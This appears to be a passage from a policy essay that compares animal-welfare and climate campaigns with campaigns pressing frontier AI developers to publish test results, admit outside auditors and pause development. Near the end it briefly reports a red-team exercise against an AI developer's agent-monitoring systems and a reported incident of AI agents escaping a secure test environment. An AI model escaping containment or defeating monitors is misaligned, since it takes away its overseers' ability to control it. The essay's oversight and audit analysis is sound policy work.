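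Johnston also doubted that AI campaigners had a demand as clearly defined as "cage-free." A campaigner asking for outside audits had to say what the audits were, who would do them and which models they covered. Companies prefer vague promises because nobody can catch them breaking one. Chicken campaigners had a similar problem when they wanted slower-growing breeds but didn't know which were best. Before the research was finished, they persuaded companies to promise to switch by 2024 to whichever breeds a named certifier approved. Johnston wished that AI had a trusted body like that, so developers could promise to run whatever tests it approved, even before anyone had written them.

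By late 2026 this objection no longer applies to publishing. Anyone can see whether a company has a safety framework, and whether it published a report on a new model by the day of release. The objection still partly applies to audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said embedded evaluators should check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Campaigners can now ask other companies for what Anthropic has given METR. But no certifier yet decides who counts as a competent auditor or what a company must do to pass.

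The objection still holds for a pause at a threshold, because the company usually defines the threshold and tests often can't show whether a model has crossed it. The delay can be precise, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models help to build better ones. So campaigners who want a promise outsiders can check should tie the delay to a visible event, such as the end of a training run, rather than a judgement about danger.

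### Eggs, oil and AI compared

The table compares the conditions that seemed to matter in the egg and climate campaigns.

| Condition | Cage-free eggs | Oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear demand | Yes | Partly, since companies choose which emissions to count | Yes for publishing, partly for audits, hardly for a pause |
| Cost to the core business | Low | High for production cuts | Low for publishing, high for a long pause |
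| Rivals follow | Often, within one industry | Not on production cuts | Likely on cheap measures, doubtful on a pause |
| Customers can switch | Yes, including to shops with cheaper eggs | Yes, but mostly to similar fuel | Yes, though some big buyers want fewer limits |
| Outsiders can check | Mostly | Partly | Publications yes, internal conduct only with access |
| Investments that discourage reversal | Cage-free barns | Few, and oil wells encourage it | Some for audits, but data centres discourage a pause |
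| Law behind the promise | In ten American states | In some countries | For publishing and some testing |

Success rates from the egg and oil industries are of little use for AI until we know what the campaigner is asking for. A demand to publish test results resembles an egg pledge, while a demand to stop training resembles BP's abandoned promise to produce 40% less oil and gas.

### The cost to the core business

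Before its share sale, Anthropic had to file a registration statement describing its plans and risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the company's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies err towards listing too many risks because investors can sue over an omission. Even so, asking Anthropic to stop this work means asking it to give up the plan it has presented to investors.

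A short delay may cost much less. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the company announced the 14-day wait and the delay in pretraining. The rise proves little, since share prices move for many reasons and investors may have welcomed something else in the announcement, but it doesn't suggest they thought a few weeks would ruin the company.

Past investment matters too. Cage-free barns, once built, make an egg pledge easier to keep, but AI developers have put most of their money into the activity that a pause would interrupt. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If these payments were spread evenly over ten years (an assumption to show the scale), the company would owe about $1.5 billion a week whether or not it was training anything. It could use the computers to serve customers or do safety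 research during a pause, so the pause would not waste all of that money. But unlike a cage-free pledge, a pause would make little use of investments made to keep the promise.

Outside audits are more like the barn, because they cost little to continue once a company has given evaluators desks and secure computers and built systems to record what its models do. Ending the audits would save little money and would make people ask why.

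### Rivals at home and in China

As in the model with a rival, a company may accept a demand it would otherwise refuse if its competitors accept it too. Anthropic is an unusually clear example. It adopted a 14-day wait by itself, but according to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic adopted alone is therefore only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if every developer had to wait. The comparison isn't exact, because Amodei may expect lawmakers to bargain the number down and Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

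According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a slowdown would be credible only if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could check on the others.

Rival American developers can move quickly when one of them goes first. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published the first pacing essay. Similarly, the caterer Compass matched a competitor's chicken pledge within 30 minutes. But Compass agreed to a written standard, while the AI executives endorsed an aim with no date or measure.

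Western campaigners have far less influence over Chinese developers, whose customers, staff and regulators are mostly in China. Amodei also rejects a full pause partly because he fears authoritarian states. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means, such as export controls on chips. If Amodei is right, competition with China is a reason to refuse a long pause but not to refuse audits or a wait of a few weeks. It is an even weaker reason to withhold test results, unless they contain details that would help a competitor or an attacker.

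### Customers who can leave and customers who can punish

ChatGPT's users can switch to Claude in minutes, and some did during the QuitGPT campaign. Switching is easy because the products are similar, as it was for Bud Light drinkers. Harris suggested a broader boycott of everything a company sells. That might expose a company like Microsoft more than one that sells only AI, but people who depend on Microsoft's software at work can't easily join.

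Egg campaigners could also target a few large buyers. In AI, a few powerful developers sell to very many customers, which is roughly the arrangement Animal Charity Evaluators thought would be hardest.

Pressure from business customers is a plausible but untested way round this. If several large banks refused to buy a model without an outside safety review, they would put the same kind of pressure on an AI developer that Home Depot and Lowe's put on Boise Cascade when they stopped buying its timber. The banks would have their own reasons to care, since they might be liable if an AI agent damaged a client's systems.

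Governments are large customers, and they can punish a company by doing more than withholding business, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. No supermarket faced pressure from such a powerful customer to keep selling caged eggs. Campaigners who win a limit on military use can therefore expect the government to push against it for as long as the company hopes to sell to the government.

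### Who owns the developers

The climate campaigns relied heavily on shareholders, and the comparison with AI is weakest here. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about three fifths at Meta. If founders with 51% of the votes oppose a proposal, it can win no more than 49%. A result of 20% would then mean that about 41% of the outside votes were in favour, so the published figures understate support among outside shareholders.

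Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal by the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, for the company to report on how it obtains data to train its AI. That is a larger share than Follow This ever won at Shell. But the vote was advisory, and it concerned the use of other people's data, not dangerous capabilities. Since then, the SEC has made it easier for companies to keep proposals off the ballot.

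Outsiders usually can't buy shares in a private developer, so they can't file shareholder proposals there. Two developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, raised a record $75 billion in June, and Anthropic broke that record in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

But Anthropic's new shareholders have little power. The company has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). An investor who tried to repeat Engine No. 1's victory at Exxon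 could not vote on most board seats and would lose any general vote the founders opposed.

The trust isn't fully independent of the people it supervises, which may make it a weaker place to take a safety demand, even though Anthropic created it to balance profit with the public good. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks like a competent governance body but not an AI safety body. It will gain power once enough founders have left. The original design also let stockholders bypass the trustees, but only with a large majority, and the size of that majority would grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)).

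Founder control can make a promise safer or more fragile. A hedge fund like Elliott, which pressed BP for higher returns, can't outvote Anthropic's founders, and a bidder can't buy the company without them to cancel an expensive safety measure. Other shareholders can't force the founders to drop a commitment they believe in, or to keep one if they change their minds. Investors can still complain publicly or refuse to buy new shares, and a falling price would matter to employees who own stock. But the findings on binding votes in *Exit versus Voice* barely apply to a company like this, where the people worth persuading are the founders and the staff.

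### Joint promises and antitrust law

If rivals are the main obstacle, the natural solution is for all of them to promise the same thing at once, but American antitrust law makes that risky. It forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one.

Customers took this argument to court within a week of the September announcements. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. They say the companies agreed to slow down when Amodei published the essay on 12 September and the other three companies' leaders publicly supported it. They argue that subscribers would get less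 for their money if the companies slowed down. They don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Courts usually want more evidence than public statements in favour of the same idea, and by the end of November Anthropic's 14-day wait was a policy of its own. But a company doesn't have to lose such a case to become more careful. Some climate investors left their coalition before any court had ruled on the "climate cartel" accusation.

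Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies could start work without one. They may both be right, because they could be talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share research on how to test a model, or invite the same evaluators, at fairly low legal risk, but the risk is much larger if they agree on how fast each may develop its next model.

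A campaign group can avoid part of the problem by asking each company separately for the same promise, as egg campaigners did with grocers. A company can also announce that it will do something if its rivals do, as Anthropic does in its scaling policy. But a group that carried private assurances from one developer to another might itself be accused of organising an illegal agreement, so it would be safer to ask in public.

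There is also reason to distrust joint promises by the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A slowdown could protect the leader's position as well as the public. This is a good argument for letting a government set the terms, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

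### Which promises are now duties

A law keeps rivals within its territory from gaining an advantage by refusing to make a safety commitment, and it avoids the antitrust problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything with each other. It also helps a commitment last when a company becomes less willing to keep it, as state bans on eggs from caged hens did for cage-free pledges.

California has gone furthest in the United States in turning AI companies' promises into legal duties. SB 53 requires large developers to produce safety frameworks and release-day reports, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties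 and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

The European Union requires more. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This last commitment is the closest any of these rules comes to a duty to pause, but signing is voluntary, Meta refused to sign, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

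Some developers want stricter laws, which would bind their rivals too. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Amodei thought early government action was "at least a year out of step" with progress.

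Congress has been debating whether a national AI law should override state ones. If a weak federal law replaced SB 53, some of the duties California imposes would become voluntary commitments again. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### Demand one: publish test results

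Publishing reports on time is the demand that most resembles an egg pledge, because it is cheap and has a natural deadline, and a missing report is easy to notice. Climate investors also got disclosure more easily than anything else they asked for. The evidence favours working with developers on what the reports should contain and reserving public criticism for those that publish late or not at all. Where SB 53 or the EU's rules apply, campaigners can complain to a regulator as well as to the press.

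We can be fairly confident that developers will keep publishing something, but less confident that it will be informative. A company can meet a demand for a report with a vague one, or leave out revealing examples, as Anthropic did in its public risk report. A better demand would name the results to publish, including failed tests and incidents, and require an outsider to confirm that the company had left out nothing important.

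### Demand two: admit outside auditors

The case for collaboration is strongest in auditing, because auditors have to see confidential systems and talk to staff, and a company is unlikely to give that access to people who have been protesting against it. For example, METR lists a March 2026 project in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

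But nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which volunteered, so we should have moderate confidence that the findings carry over to companies that are already sympathetic and low confidence that they carry over to the rest. A reluctant developer probably needs some pressure, and the best source may be researchers who ask about audits before accepting a job. Campaigners can also point to Anthropic's example and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommended similar steps across the industry.

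How campaigners treat the first company to agree will affect the others. Johnston, commenting on an animal campaign, warned against giving companies the message that "We'll punish you even if you make progress". If Anthropic lets auditors in and gets only a longer list of demands, its rivals will have less reason to do the same. Yet campaigners who stop criticising Anthropic altogether would give it the kind of protection from criticism that companies look for in a partner. They can avoid both mistakes by praising the access and criticising any problems the auditors find.

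The promise should also cover what happens if the company and its auditor fall out. An auditor that the company can dismiss quietly has little independence. The company could promise to announce any dismissal, let the auditor publish the reasons, and give notice before reducing the auditor's access. The company loses nothing by these terms while things are going well, so the time to ask for them is before the first damaging report.

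### Demand three: pause at a threshold

Neither confrontation nor collaboration has led a company to make a lasting promise to stop, on its own, for as long as necessary. Anthropic dropped the promise that collaboration had obtained, and marches and hunger strikes obtained none. The demand also meets almost none of the conditions in the table. We can be fairly confident that a voluntary promise of this kind would not survive a close race.

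The evidence points instead towards an obligation to pause that covers all the leading developers and that an official can enforce. Campaigners would then mainly pressure governments, while people with access to the companies work out what should trigger a pause and how to check compliance. Confidence in this approach has to be low because no government has yet imposed such a pause. The support comes from state egg laws and OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, and neither has been tested by a decision as expensive as a pause.

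Some developers might at least welcome the attempt. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' petition for tools to pace AI development. Amodei has written that if Anthropic stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". That statement includes no threshold or date, and it names nobody outside the company to decide when it applies.

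Until there is a law, a short delay of fixed length is a more realistic request. Companies have shown they can tolerate one. OpenAI paused training for a second time in September 2026, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline. Campaigners could ask OpenAI and Google to match Anthropic's 14-day wait, and ask Anthropic to publicly promise to extend its wait to 60 days if they do. Evaluators inside the companies could check the dates.
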